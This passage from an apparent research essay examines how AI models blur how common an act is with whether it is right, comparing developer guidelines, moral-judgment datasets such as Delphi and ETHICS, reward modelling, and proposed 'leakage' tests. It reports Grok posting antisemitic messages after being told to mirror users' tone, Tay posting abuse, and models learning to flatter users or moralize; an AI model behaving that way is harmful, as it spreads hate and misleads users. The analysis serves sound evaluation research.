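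"Often considered the better choice" has a different problem. It reports what people think when the user expects a verdict. The facts that follow are more useful. The user asked what was better, not only what was better for the buyer, so what happens to shelter dogs is part of the answer, and the risk of alienating someone is a poor reason to leave it out. A good reply would keep the facts about shelters and bad breeders, drop the appeal to popular opinion, and add how to recognize a breeder who treats dogs well.

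The third question is factual: "What is a jirga, and do people still use them in Afghanistan?" The approved reply explains that a jirga is a council of elders that settles disputes under customary law, that many communities value it, and that critics object to rulings that conflict with national law or human rights. The rejected reply adds that modern courts should probably replace jirgas. OpenAI is right to reject it, because the user didn't ask whether jirgas should be replaced.

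The approved reply rightly mentions both approval and criticism without adopting either. It could be more exact about who holds each view, because the elders who sit on a jirga and the people bound by its rulings may value it differently. If the user then asked whether a jirga may order a family to hand over a daughter to settle a feud, the model should stop reporting perspectives and say that this is wrong. OpenAI's exception for fundamental rights should cover this case, but the example doesn't include it. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in 2026 have answers so obvious that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

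### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes that it emphasizes character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. The constitution therefore has fewer passages that resemble instructions for answering "Is it normal?" and more that a model would have to work out how to apply.

Anthropic counts lecturing or moralizing when nobody asked among the familiar faults of an overcautious assistant. It also holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people's. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Avoiding false impressions often means not implying that something is acceptable because it's common. For example, if a driver asks whether it's OK to read texts at the wheel, Claude shouldn't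 reply only that 38% of drivers do.

The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because the one about lecturing mainly covers remarks that nobody requested and the one about honesty mainly covers what Claude does say. Both apply in cases like that of the man who hasn't told his wife about his syphilis and asked only how common affairs are. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer relevant information by default and to care about people outside the conversation, so the constitution as a whole supports speaking up for the wife. It sets no threshold for less serious cases and leaves them to Claude's judgment.

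On contested topics, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with very different convictions. Claude should offer balanced information in neutral terms and generally keep its own opinions on hot-button issues to itself. This restraint is meant for questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The number of people who disagree doesn't determine whether a question qualifies, because uninformed people can disagree about anything. But like OpenAI's "valid opposing perspective", the standard requires someone to judge who counts as reasonable.

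Anthropic wants Claude to approach moral questions with the rigor and humility it would bring to open empirical ones, and to spread its confidence across different moral views instead of adopting a single theory. Under this approach, common practice can be evidence about what is right, though the evidence is weak and varies in strength. A humble model can still be more certain about some moral questions than others. For example, it can be unsure whether euthanasia is permissible but quite sure that padding an expense claim is wrong.

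Anthropic asks Claude to keep a very strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways and respecting basic values that most people share, such as opposition to murder, lying and exploitation. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with those values, Claude should suspect the reasoning. This uses wide agreement as a check on moral argument. The check makes sense for an AI system because a long chain of plausible steps ending in "so this murder is justified" is much more likely to be wrong than the consensus against murder.

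The default limits Claude's actions, but Anthropic leaves Claude free to reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, and nothing in the passage implies that an act is acceptable because it is common. People often lie, for example, yet Anthropic includes opposition to lying in its list of shared values, so the list depends on what people approve of, not what they do. People can also approve of things that are wrong. In Virginia in 1850, the conventional thing was to help return people who had escaped slavery, while opposition to exploitation and abuse was a reason to refuse, so the default would have given conflicting advice. A model in that position should follow the value over the local custom, and the passage's wording supports this by putting special weight on the basic values.

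### What a ban on phrases can do

Meta suggested a system prompt for Llama 4 in 2025 that tells the model never to lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive. The prompt also bans phrases that imply moral superiority or a sense of authority, such as "it's important to", "it's unethical to" and "Remember…".

A ban like this can remove some irritating habits. The banned phrases often open a paragraph the user didn't want, and a developer can search the replies to check whether they are gone. Because the prompt is ordinary text, the ban takes effect without retraining, and a company that runs Llama on its own computers can delete it just as easily.

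The ban can't remove the judgment behind the phrases. Like Hart and colleagues' word counts, it misses moralizing in other words, such as "I wonder what your wife would think", and catches innocent advice, such as "It's important to take these tablets with food". Meta wrote that its list was incomplete, so a model might also avoid kinds of moralizing that aren't listed. To do that, it has to recognize them by what a sentence does in the conversation, and a list of phrases helps little with that.

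A ban on phrases also doesn't tell the model what to say instead. Someone who asks whether it's wrong to read a partner's messages is asking a moral question. If the model has learned to avoid "it's unethical to", it may answer with the easiest true statement left, that many people do it, and so replace a moral judgment with a fact about common behavior.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, began publishing its system prompts in May 2025. One later version tells Grok to treat users as adults and not to moralize or lecture when they ask something edgy. This is better than a list of phrases because it names the behavior. It still leaves open what Grok should do when the user asks for a moral judgment, and a model could take it as a reason to withhold one. For controversial questions, xAI has also told Grok to search for sources representing all parties. That is a method for finding out what people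 claim and what they approve of. It doesn't help Grok decide who is right, and if many of the sources are posts on X, it measures the approval of people who post on X.

xAI has already seen what can happen when a model takes its cue from the people around it. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed outdated instructions, including one to pick up the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. Grok had gone along with extremist users. The episode involved much more than moral advice, and the instruction was not the only one at fault, but it is a warning about telling a model to match its company.

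### Paying a cleaner in cash

Suppose a user asks, "Is it OK to pay a cleaner in cash to avoid tax?" Paying in cash is legal, but hiding the payment is a problem. The cleaner, the householder or both may owe the tax, depending on the country and whether the cleaner is an employee. Many people think small cash jobs are harmless.

The table shows what each set of instructions seems to call for. These are readings of the texts, and no model produced the replies.

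| Instructions | Reply the text seems to call for | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, 2025, if the model treats the question as morally contested | The tax rules, the range of attitudes to cash work and the arguments on each side, with no verdict | The user hears that many people don't mind, and takes it as a yes |
| Model Spec, 2025, if the model sees no valid opposing view | A plain no, without trying to persuade | The reply may leave out the reason |
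| Model Spec, 2026 | Help with what the user wants, which may be a cheaper or simpler arrangement, and a mention of consequences for the cleaner | The model may stay objective when the user wanted a judgment |
| Claude's constitution | A tactful no with a short reason, and the legal way to do it | Claude may add more caveats than the question needs |
| Llama 4 prompt | A casual answer without "it's unethical to" | The statistic or the risk of getting caught may replace the moral answer |
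| Grok prompts, 2025 | A blunt answer about the law, without a lecture | Grok may take a moral verdict for a lecture and leave it out |

The two readings of the 2025 Spec matter most because they lead to opposite kinds of reply and the text doesn't clearly favor either. OpenAI had neutrality in mind for questions like whether euthanasia should be legal, and a straight answer for questions like whether tall people may play sports. Tax on a cleaner's wages is somewhere between them, as most everyday moral questions are. The model could note that people disagree about cash work and stop there. If it also considered whether the disagreement is about anything more than convenience, it would probably answer no.

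A reply along these lines would fit most of the documents:

> Paying in cash is fine, but hiding the payment from the tax office isn't. Other taxpayers make up the difference, and your cleaner could lose benefits that depend on declared earnings. Who has to report it depends on where you live and whether the cleaner is your employee.

It takes a stance, so it would break OpenAI's 2025 rule on the strictest reading. Nothing in it would need to change if the user replied that everyone on the street pays in cash.

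### The dispute over neutrality

The best argument for neutrality is based on how many people use these models. A friend who tells you that euthanasia is wrong is only one of many people you hear from, but a company whose model gives that opinion to hundreds of millions of users could shift a whole society's view, and nobody elected it to do that. Chatbots did change people's moral judgments in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues. Users can still get the arguments from a model that doesn't give its opinion.

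OpenAI connects this with who should control AI. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". A model that imposed its maker's morality on everyone would fit badly with that aim.

Critics reply that no developer can be completely neutral. OpenAI decided that its models should pass moral judgment on slavery but not on euthanasia, and Galatolo and colleagues argue that setting any limit on the principles an assistant accepts is also not neutral. OpenAI partly concedes the point in the 2025 edition of its guidelines, which warns that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". A reply that only describes current laws and norms can do the same, because those laws and norms are the status quo.

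Neutrality can also be little use to the person asking, such as someone who is deciding whether to report a parent's fraud and may have nobody else to talk to. The risk of mass influence is also smaller here than when a model repeats a position on public policy to millions of voters, because the right answer depends on the details of one family's life.

Reticence therefore seems justified for questions like euthanasia, where informed people agree on most of the facts and still disagree, and where one company giving everyone the same answer would carry political weight. It is much harder to justify for padded expenses or a cleaner's undeclared pay. The scale argument also doesn't justify reporting norms in place of a verdict. Deutchman and colleagues' participants changed their beliefs about what others approve of after seeing a single percentage, so a model that gives hundreds of millions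 of people the majority view instead of its own is still influencing them. A model that won't give a verdict on euthanasia can say so, set out the arguments about suffering, consent and pressure on the vulnerable, and mention what the public thinks only as a fact about the public.

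## Training a model to keep the two questions apart

A developer can instruct a model not to lecture or make excuses, but the model gets most of its habits from data. It can learn from ordinary text to confuse what is common with what is right, and labels and ratings can then make the confusion worse.

### What text records

People write about what seems worth telling. Hardly anyone posts that they paid for their groceries, while a shoplifter's confession may attract hundreds of replies. A model that estimated how common shoplifting is from how often people mention it would guess far too high. It would guess too low for habits people find too dull or embarrassing to mention, such as talking to themselves. The replies to the confession don't settle whether shoplifting is wrong either, since they come only from people who chose to reply.

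A model that learns to predict text also learns people's bad arguments. When a forum comment begins "Everyone pads their expenses, so", the next words are quite likely to be something like "it's fine", and a good model will predict them. Post-training therefore starts from a model that has already learned the step from "everyone does it" to "it's fine". The pull toward the ideal can also begin before post-training, since the Llama models that Sivaprasad and colleagues tested already showed it then.

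### Labels that answer more than one question

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people about norms directly, but then a lot depends on what they ask. For *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had American crowdworkers describe circumstances in which a behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. The resulting dataset of 155,000 norms is especially strong on context. It records, for example, that drinking coffee in a cafe is fine for a customer but not for a barista at work. But the definition of each label combines a claim about duty with a claim about frequency.

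| Label | Meaning in terms of duty | Meaning in terms of frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Required | Very likely |
| Okay | Permitted | Moderately likely |
| Unexpected | Forbidden, stigmatized or taboo | Very unlikely |

Suppose few nurses on a busy ward get the required second check on a dangerous drug. Getting the check is "expected" by the middle column and "unexpected" by the last one. A crowdworker has to pick a label, and the model's training data doesn't record which meaning the crowdworker had in mind. "Stigmatized" also involves social approval.

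Ziems and colleagues wanted norms that describe observable social life, and they cite Cialdini, whose work separated what people do from what they approve of. But GPT-3 suggested the roles and behaviors for each setting, and crowdworkers supplied the circumstances from their own knowledge, so nobody observed or counted what people did. When other people checked a sample, a majority judged only about half of the entries fully correct.

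An earlier dataset, *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), separated the two notions better. Crowdworkers read one-sentence descriptions of 104,000 situations and wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The instructions were to explain the basics of social norms as one would to a five-year-old. Workers then labeled how good or bad the action was, how many people would probably agree, how much cultural pressure people felt about it and whether it was legal. They labeled some actions as morally neutral even though people feel strong pressure to do or avoid them.

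None of the labels records how many people run a blender at 5am. The agreement label usually comes from one worker guessing what others think, so pluralistic ignorance can skew it. The situations aren't representative of everyday life either, because about 60% of them come from two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one for people who wonder whether they behaved badly.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the dataset whose labels Kim and Flanigan later used. The paper cites Hume on the difference between what is and what should be, and adds that a model trained on text might therefore not learn much about what should be. The dataset's labels for everyday morality nevertheless rest on agreement. Several crowdworkers relabeled each short scenario, and the researchers threw out scenarios with low agreement. They kept longer stories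 from Reddit only if at least 100 people had voted and at least 95% of them agreed.

Filtering by agreement gives clean data, but for most of the acts that remain, the questions have the same answer. "I broke into a building" describes something that is rare, condemned by most people and usually wrong. A model could label it correctly by learning either what is wrong or what most Americans condemn. If every example is like this, the labels contain no information about which of the two the model should learn.

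### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online, where anyone could describe an act and get a moral judgment. The technology is now outdated, but Delphi remains the clearest case of a system that turned reports of what people think into verdicts. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to reproduce 1.7 million judgments, nearly nine tenths of them from Social Chemistry (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). About 21,000 came from ETHICS, although Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that their dataset was big enough to test a model's grasp of ethics but too small to teach it soundly.

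To convert each Social Chemistry entry into a question and answer, the researchers took the action, sometimes with the situation around it, and trained the model to answer with the crowdworker's judgment. For "Running a blender at 5am", the answer was "It's rude". The researchers did not use the labels for agreement, cultural pressure and legality. In another format, the model read a statement such as "women cannot be scientists" and had to predict whether society in general agrees, but Delphi would answer "No, women can", as though someone had asked whether the statement was true.

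Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, but the public soon found bad answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi answered that it was okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion, and that visitors easily got it to make racist and pro-genocidal statements. The institute added a disclaimer within days.

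Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project, including ETHICS. Averaging moral opinions treats the majority's view as correct by definition, whereas a crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate because the ox has a weight and individual errors cancel out. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could inherit those prejudices and present them as morality. The paper also points out that Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you're Mormon and to drinking coffee if you're pregnant, although the first answer reports a religious rule and the second gives health advice.

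The paper's other main argument is that Delphi's makers can't call it descriptive, because any model that gives moral judgments is prescriptive. This is right about Delphi, which answered "It's rude", but it wouldn't apply to every model trained on the same data. A model could be trained to answer "Most of the Americans we asked would call this rude", which is a description.

The 2025 journal version defends the project but doesn't fully answer this point. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts the judgments of a particular group, mainly educated white Americans, and that publishing those judgments doesn't mean endorsing them. They also say that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They cite as their model a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to find the principles behind people's morality by studying their judgments of many cases. Rawls later argued that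 principles of justice must also correct those judgments, and Jiang and colleagues agree that crowd opinion alone isn't enough. This reasonably explains what the researchers intended, but a user who typed in a question could still read "It's wrong" with no mention of whose opinion it was.

One of the researchers' experiments comes close to testing whether Delphi could tell "is" from "ought". They combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, or about 105. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2%, or about 16. They take this to mean that the model had learned both how the world is and how people want it to be. They may be right, but "have the right" is ambiguous. It can mean that a government respects the right, that the law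 grants it or that morality demands it, and the researchers counted every rejection as bias, whichever meaning Delphi's answer reflected.

After Delphi, researchers continued to judge models by whether they matched people's opinions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that most focused on agreement with human judgments. A model that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic problems would get many of the problems wrong because people do, and the same can happen with ethics.

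### Changing the question changes the label

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it is safe to collect facts from labelers and let software apply the rule. The study used four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. For each code, the researchers took 2,000 pictures or comments and had 20 people in each of two groups label every item. One group answered only whether each feature was present, for example whether a dog was large, and the software recorded a violation if anyone said yes to any of the three. The other group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it and selected the features that justified the decision.

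The first method found more violations under all four codes, although logically the two should agree. The share of labelers whose answers amounted to a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 38% of the meal pictures, and to 63% of the meal pictures that people found hard to agree on. Telling the first group what the labels were about, such as whether clothes were suitable for an office, didn't remove the difference.

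The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgments. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Using these labels reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. For the comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

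Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Some of the gap may instead come from labeling errors. If a labeler wrongly says yes to 5% of questions about features, three questions produce at least one wrong yes 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and one is enough for a violation. The researchers point out that people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging violations, which counts against this explanation. But those people were selecting reasons for a decision they had already made, so they may not have checked every feature as carefully.

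The study shows that developers can't safely collect answers to one question and use them to calculate the answers to another, even when the calculation looks trivial. It doesn't show that labels for prevalence distort a model's moral judgments, because the questions were whether a dog is large and whether it breaks the rule. Neither question was about how many tenants keep large dogs or whether the rule is fair.

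The terms "descriptive" and "prescriptive" can mislead in this field because neither refers to how common something is. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call labeling "descriptive" when it invites people to give their own opinions, and "prescriptive" when people must apply someone else's guidelines.

| Work | What "descriptive" refers to |
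|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues | What most people do |
| Forbes and colleagues, on their label for cultural pressure | What people feel social pressure to do |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Whether a feature is present |
| Röttger and colleagues | Labels that record the labelers' own opinions |

The distinction that Röttger and colleagues draw is still useful. They asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.20 for people giving their own view and 0.78 for people with detailed guidelines. It was only 0.15 for people given a short definition of hate speech without the guidelines. The high agreement in the second group shows that the guidelines were clear, but it doesn't show whether they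 were right.

### What ratings reward

After labels come ratings. In a common form of post-training, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts their choices:

P(rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*d*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

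Post-training favors replies that raters score highly, so the model learns the raters' preferences. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred replies that took their side, so a rater who has cut the same corners as the user may well prefer "everyone does it" to a plain no. Raters can also reward the opposite fault. If a company tells them to pick the less harmful reply, one that ends with a paragraph on integrity looks safer, and the rater doesn't have to read such paragraphs every day. A model can therefore learn to reassure people in some conversations and preach in others, depending on what the raters rewarded.

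Anthropic ran into the second problem when it replaced some of the human raters with a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues had a model criticize and revise its own replies according to written principles, then choose between pairs of replies using similar principles. Too much of this training made the assistant harsh toward users or prone to stock phrases of comfort, so one principle told the model to choose the less harmful reply but avoid any that were "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive". When Anthropic published a list of Claude's principles in 2023, it said that models trained this way had sometimes become judgmental or annoying, and that it had added principles asking for a proportionate response.

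These principles address moralizing directly, at the stage where the habit forms, but they don't address the opposite failure of excusing something because it is common. If a user asks about adding a few extra miles to an expense claim, the reply "Lots of people do that" isn't preachy and hardly looks harmful. A model choosing between that reply and a clumsy but correct "no, that's dishonest" could easily pick the wrong one.

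### Training on pairs

A better approach would store the two answers separately from the start. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a small system that does this. It reads simple sentences and fills in a form for each behavior, with one slot for how often people do it, from "never" to "continuously", and another for whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. "People never eat on the bus" affects only the first slot, and "You should not eat on the bus" affects only the second. To show why the distinction matters, the paper gives the example of cheating, which is common although few people would call it permissible.

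The system can also leave a slot empty. It represents what it has learned about a claim with two numbers, the weight of evidence for the claim and the weight that doesn't contradict it. Values of 0 and 1, respectively, mean complete ignorance. Suppose two people say that cheating is impermissible, and the system gives each statement a weight of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The combined weight of evidence is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. It stays at 0.84 even if a thousand people then report that students often cheat.

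This is close to what an assistant needs, but the second slot holds whatever people have told the system, so it records what people approve of. The system also interprets sentences using handwritten rules, which wouldn't work for ordinary conversation. The following recipe applies the same idea to a modern assistant. It is a proposal and has not itself been tested experimentally.

The first step is to include acts for which the two questions have different answers. If 90% of the common acts in a training set are harmless, a model can answer 90% of the moral questions about them correctly just by knowing that they are common. If the set has equal numbers of common and wrong, common and harmless, rare and wrong, and rare and harmless acts, that shortcut works only half the time. In the real world, common acts are somewhat more likely to be all right, so developers should use a balanced set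 to teach the difference between the questions, not how often each kind of act occurs.

The second step is to write sets of prompts that differ only in the question: what share of a named group does something, whether most of the group would approve of it, and whether it is wrong. Some prompts should use ambiguous wording, such as "Is it normal to...?", with a reply that covers both likely meanings. Without these ambiguous prompts, the model may learn only to give a number when it sees "what share".

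Each question needs its own label from a suitable source. Prevalence should come from surveys or counts, with the group, date and method attached, and should be marked "unknown" when nobody has measured it. Approval should come from many members of the group giving their own opinions, which is descriptive labeling in Röttger and colleagues' sense. The moral label should come with a reason and follow written guidelines that outsiders can read and dispute, and labelers should be able to mark the question as open. Different people should supply each label, because a labeler who disapproves of an act may underestimate how common it is.

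The last step is a reward that penalizes both failures:

*R* = *C* − *T* − *M*

Here *C* is 1 if the reply correctly answers the question and 0 if it doesn't. *T* is 1 if the reply treats what is common as acceptable, and *M* is 1 if it moralizes. A moral remark that prevents serious harm, like telling the man with syphilis to warn his wife, doesn't count toward *M*.

The figures on drivers provide an example pair of questions. Question A is "What share of American drivers have read a text or email at the wheel in the past month?" Question B is "Is it wrong for American drivers to read a text or email at the wheel?" The prevalence label is 38%, the approval label is that 94% expect disapproval, and the moral label is "wrong", with the reason given in the table.

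| Reply | Reward for question A | Reward for question B |
|---|---|---|
| "In a 2025 survey, 38% said they had." | 1 | −1 |
| "It's wrong, because it risks other people's lives for a message that can nearly always wait." | −1 | 1 |
| Both sentences | 0 | 1 |
| "People see this differently." | 0 | 0 |

Answering question B with only the statistic gets −1 because it implies that the behavior is permissible. Giving the verdict in response to question A also gets −1, because the user didn't ask for it.

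Both penalties are necessary. Without *M*, giving both sentences would earn the full reward for either question, so the model would learn to attach a verdict to every statistic. Without *T*, when someone wanted a judgment, a bare statistic would be penalized no more than an evasion. A grader that sometimes misclassified requested verdicts as moralizing would then push the model toward statistics. *C* matters too, because a model could avoid both penalties by never answering.

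Pairs also protect against raters' general tastes. Suppose a reward model ignores the question and simply scores the verdict *d* points above the statistic, because it has learned that raters like displays of virtue. The correct preferences are the statistic for question A and the verdict for question B, and the probability it gives to both is

σ(−*d*) × σ(*d*)

This product is largest when *d* is 0, at one quarter. At *d* = 2 it falls to about 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.11. A preference for reassurance would make *d* negative, which lowers the product by as much as a positive *d* of the same size. The reward model can exceed one quarter only by taking the question into account.

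The grader that decides *T* and *M* is the weak point, because neither word lists nor language models detect moralizing reliably. People would have to check a good share of the grades, especially for replies that imply permission without stating it.

### Who chooses the fixed points

Even with separate labels for the two questions, someone has to write the moral ones. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) argues that they can't come from observation alone. A system that learns all its norms from other people will learn good ones only if it happens to learn from people who have them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016, was posting abuse within a day. Olson proposes giving such systems a few fixed moral principles, such as one against harming others, that data can't override. The system could still use a hateful post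 as evidence of what some people believe, but not as evidence of what is right.

Olson would check this by training a system on ordinary judgments and then on the same judgments reversed. The second round of training should change its judgment about what to wear to a meeting, which depends on what people expect, but not its judgment about hitting someone with a bat. Turiel tested children for the same distinction by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the principal allowed it.

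Jiang and colleagues similarly combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing and causing pain. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on deliberately difficult cases and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. The combined system labeled "mass genocide for greater good" as wrong, even though the original Delphi had rated the part about achieving a greater good favorably. The gain is modest, and because the researchers measured accuracy against people's judgments, it can't show whether the rules would have helped where most people are mistaken.

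Olson raises the objection that somebody has to choose the principles, and compares the programmer to a god whose commands are right only because he gives them. He answers that the principles should be so abstract that they depend little on any one society. This makes them easier to accept, but people then disagree about how to apply them. For example, nearly everyone agrees that we shouldn't harm others, but that principle doesn't settle whether "others" includes chickens.

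If a developer leaves the principles out, the crowdworkers and Reddit users who supplied the labels make the choice instead. A developer who writes the principles down can still choose badly, but people who think chickens matter morally can at least find the sentence they disagree with.

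## Testing whether a model keeps them apart

A developer who has trained a model on separate labels for prevalence, approval and morality still needs to check that it learned to distinguish them. The usual tests of moral judgment can't show this, because they often take people's opinions as the right answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, covers 69 studies. Of these, 52 compared models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowdworkers or experts, and only 10 assessed whether a judgment was reasonable even if it didn't match the standard.

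### What agreement with Reddit measures

Such answers are easy to collect from the Reddit forum that ELEPHANT also used, where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. Readers comment and vote on each other's comments, and the verdict in the highest-scoring comment becomes the official one. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from the forum. For each post, the models had to choose one of the forum's five verdicts: the poster was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or the post gave too little information to judge.

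They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. GPT-4 agreed most with Reddit, with an alpha of 0.34. Llama 2 7B scored −0.29. It blamed the poster in 79% of cases, while Reddit did so in 17%. Newer models have replaced all seven, but the problem with this kind of scoring remains.

Redditors sided with the poster in 76.4% of the posts, so a program that always sided with the poster would match about 76% of the official verdicts. Alpha corrects for this, and by a rough calculation the program would score about −0.1. But many benchmarks report a plain percentage of matches, which means little unless we know what a program that always gives the same answer would score.

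The larger problem is that even a perfect alpha would show only that a model can predict the forum's favorite comment. Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that agreement with Redditors, who tend to be young, male, educated and liberal, doesn't necessarily mean a model is well aligned. They also point out that people who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who have done something obviously immoral.

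In one of the posts, the poster's sister, who has social anxiety, was too embarrassed to ask a shop assistant for emergency contraception, and the poster told her to do it herself. The top comment blamed the poster, because the time to teach someone to talk to strangers is when little is at stake, such as when she wants a coffee, rather than when she risks an unwanted pregnancy. GPT-3.5 also blamed the poster, but for lacking empathy with the sister's anxiety, and it didn't mention the risk of pregnancy. The comment gave the best reason for the verdict, and that reason would be equally good however many votes the comment received. A benchmark that compares only verdicts would mark GPT-3.5 as correct even though it missed that reason.

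*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predicted people's average ratings of everyday behavior more accurately than individual people did. An assistant needs that skill to tell someone what the neighbors will think, but predicting approval isn't enough to answer a question about what is right.

Researchers can measure approval openly. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged whether various choices were socially appropriate, and could earn a £0.50 bonus for picking the most common answer. The bonus encourages people who disagree with the majority to report the majority's view, so the answers measure approval well but are a poor guide to what participants themselves think is right.

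### Changing only the percentage

A more direct test varies only how common an act is. The following version adapts the experiments by Deutchman and colleagues, who told people that 20% or 80% of a group did something.

1. Describe an act by members of a named group, including the facts that bear on whether it is right.
2. Say that 20% of the group does it. In a separate conversation, say that 80% does.
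3. Each time, ask how morally acceptable the act is, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).
4. Subtract the first rating from the second.

For an act whose morality doesn't depend on how common it is, the result is the leakage:

leakage = rating at 80% − rating at 20%

In an invented example, sales staff at a firm claim expenses for miles they didn't drive, without the firm's agreement. A model rates the practice 2.1 when 20% of the staff do it and 3.0 when 80% do. The leakage is 0.9. It should be about zero, because in both cases the firm pays for miles that nobody drove. The prompt has to mention that the firm hasn't agreed, or the model could reasonably infer from the 80% that the managers know about the extra miles and don't mind.

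Now suppose the act is greeting a new acquaintance with a kiss on the cheek, and the model's rating rises from 3.0 to 5.5. This change is proper because the percentage of people who greet each other that way affects how the acquaintance is likely to feel, which bears on whether the kiss is acceptable. The kiss will probably be unwelcome where few people do it, but the acquaintance will expect it where most people do.

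The test needs both kinds of item because a bad model can do perfectly on either kind alone.

| Model (invented) | Change for padded expenses | Change for the greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores percentages | 0 | 0 |
| Follows percentages everywhere | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The model in the example | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Keeps the questions apart | About 0 | 2.5 |

A test should include both acts like padding expenses, which are wrong however common they are, and customs like greetings, which vary from place to place. If it included only the first kind, a model could get top marks by ignoring what percentage of people do something, even though it would then advise travelers to greet people the same way everywhere. A model that approves anything enough people do would score well on greetings alone.

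*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers et al., 2026) recommends the same approach for moral tests in general. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, explains it with the example of lying to a spouse. The lie is usually acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. A good test varies both kinds of detail and checks that the model responds only to the relevant kind. How common an act is should strongly affect a model's answer about which greeting to use, but not its answer about whether padding expenses is acceptable.

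How common an act is can affect what people ought to do. For example, the number of tax evaders affects what we can fairly ask of a builder who competes with them, so a model's rating of the builder's own evasion should perhaps rise a little as that number grows. Whoever writes the test should record the expected change for each item, and the reason for it, before running any model, and should report disputed items separately.

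Unlike agreement scores, leakage is useful even when people disagree about the correct rating. Someone who would rate padding 1 and someone who would rate it 4 can both accept that the rating shouldn't rise as more people do it. This avoids much of Snoswell and colleagues' objection to moral benchmarks, that reasonable people disagree about most hard cases and so there is no single right answer to score against. But the test doesn't check whether the ratings are correct, so a model that rated slavery 6 at both percentages would have no leakage. Developers therefore need a separate test of whether a model's moral answers are any good.

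Testers can also use the same descriptions to ask the model how many people do the act and how many approve of it, like the three questions in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*. When the percentage in the prompt changes from 20% to 80%, the model's estimate of how many people do the act should rise, and its estimate of how many approve may reasonably rise too. If the first estimate doesn't change, the model has ignored the percentage, and a leakage of zero is not evidence that it separates what people do from what they ought to do.

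*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers a precedent for this kind of test. It measured how much ratings of acceptability changed when only an emotional cue changed. For widely shared norms, positive emotions raised Llama-3.1-8B's ratings by 1.18 points on average, and negative emotions lowered them by 0.87. The ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash hardly changed. The strongest models may be equally unaffected by the percentage of people who do something, but this needs testing, because a percentage looks much more like evidence than a mood does.

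### Making the ratings reliable

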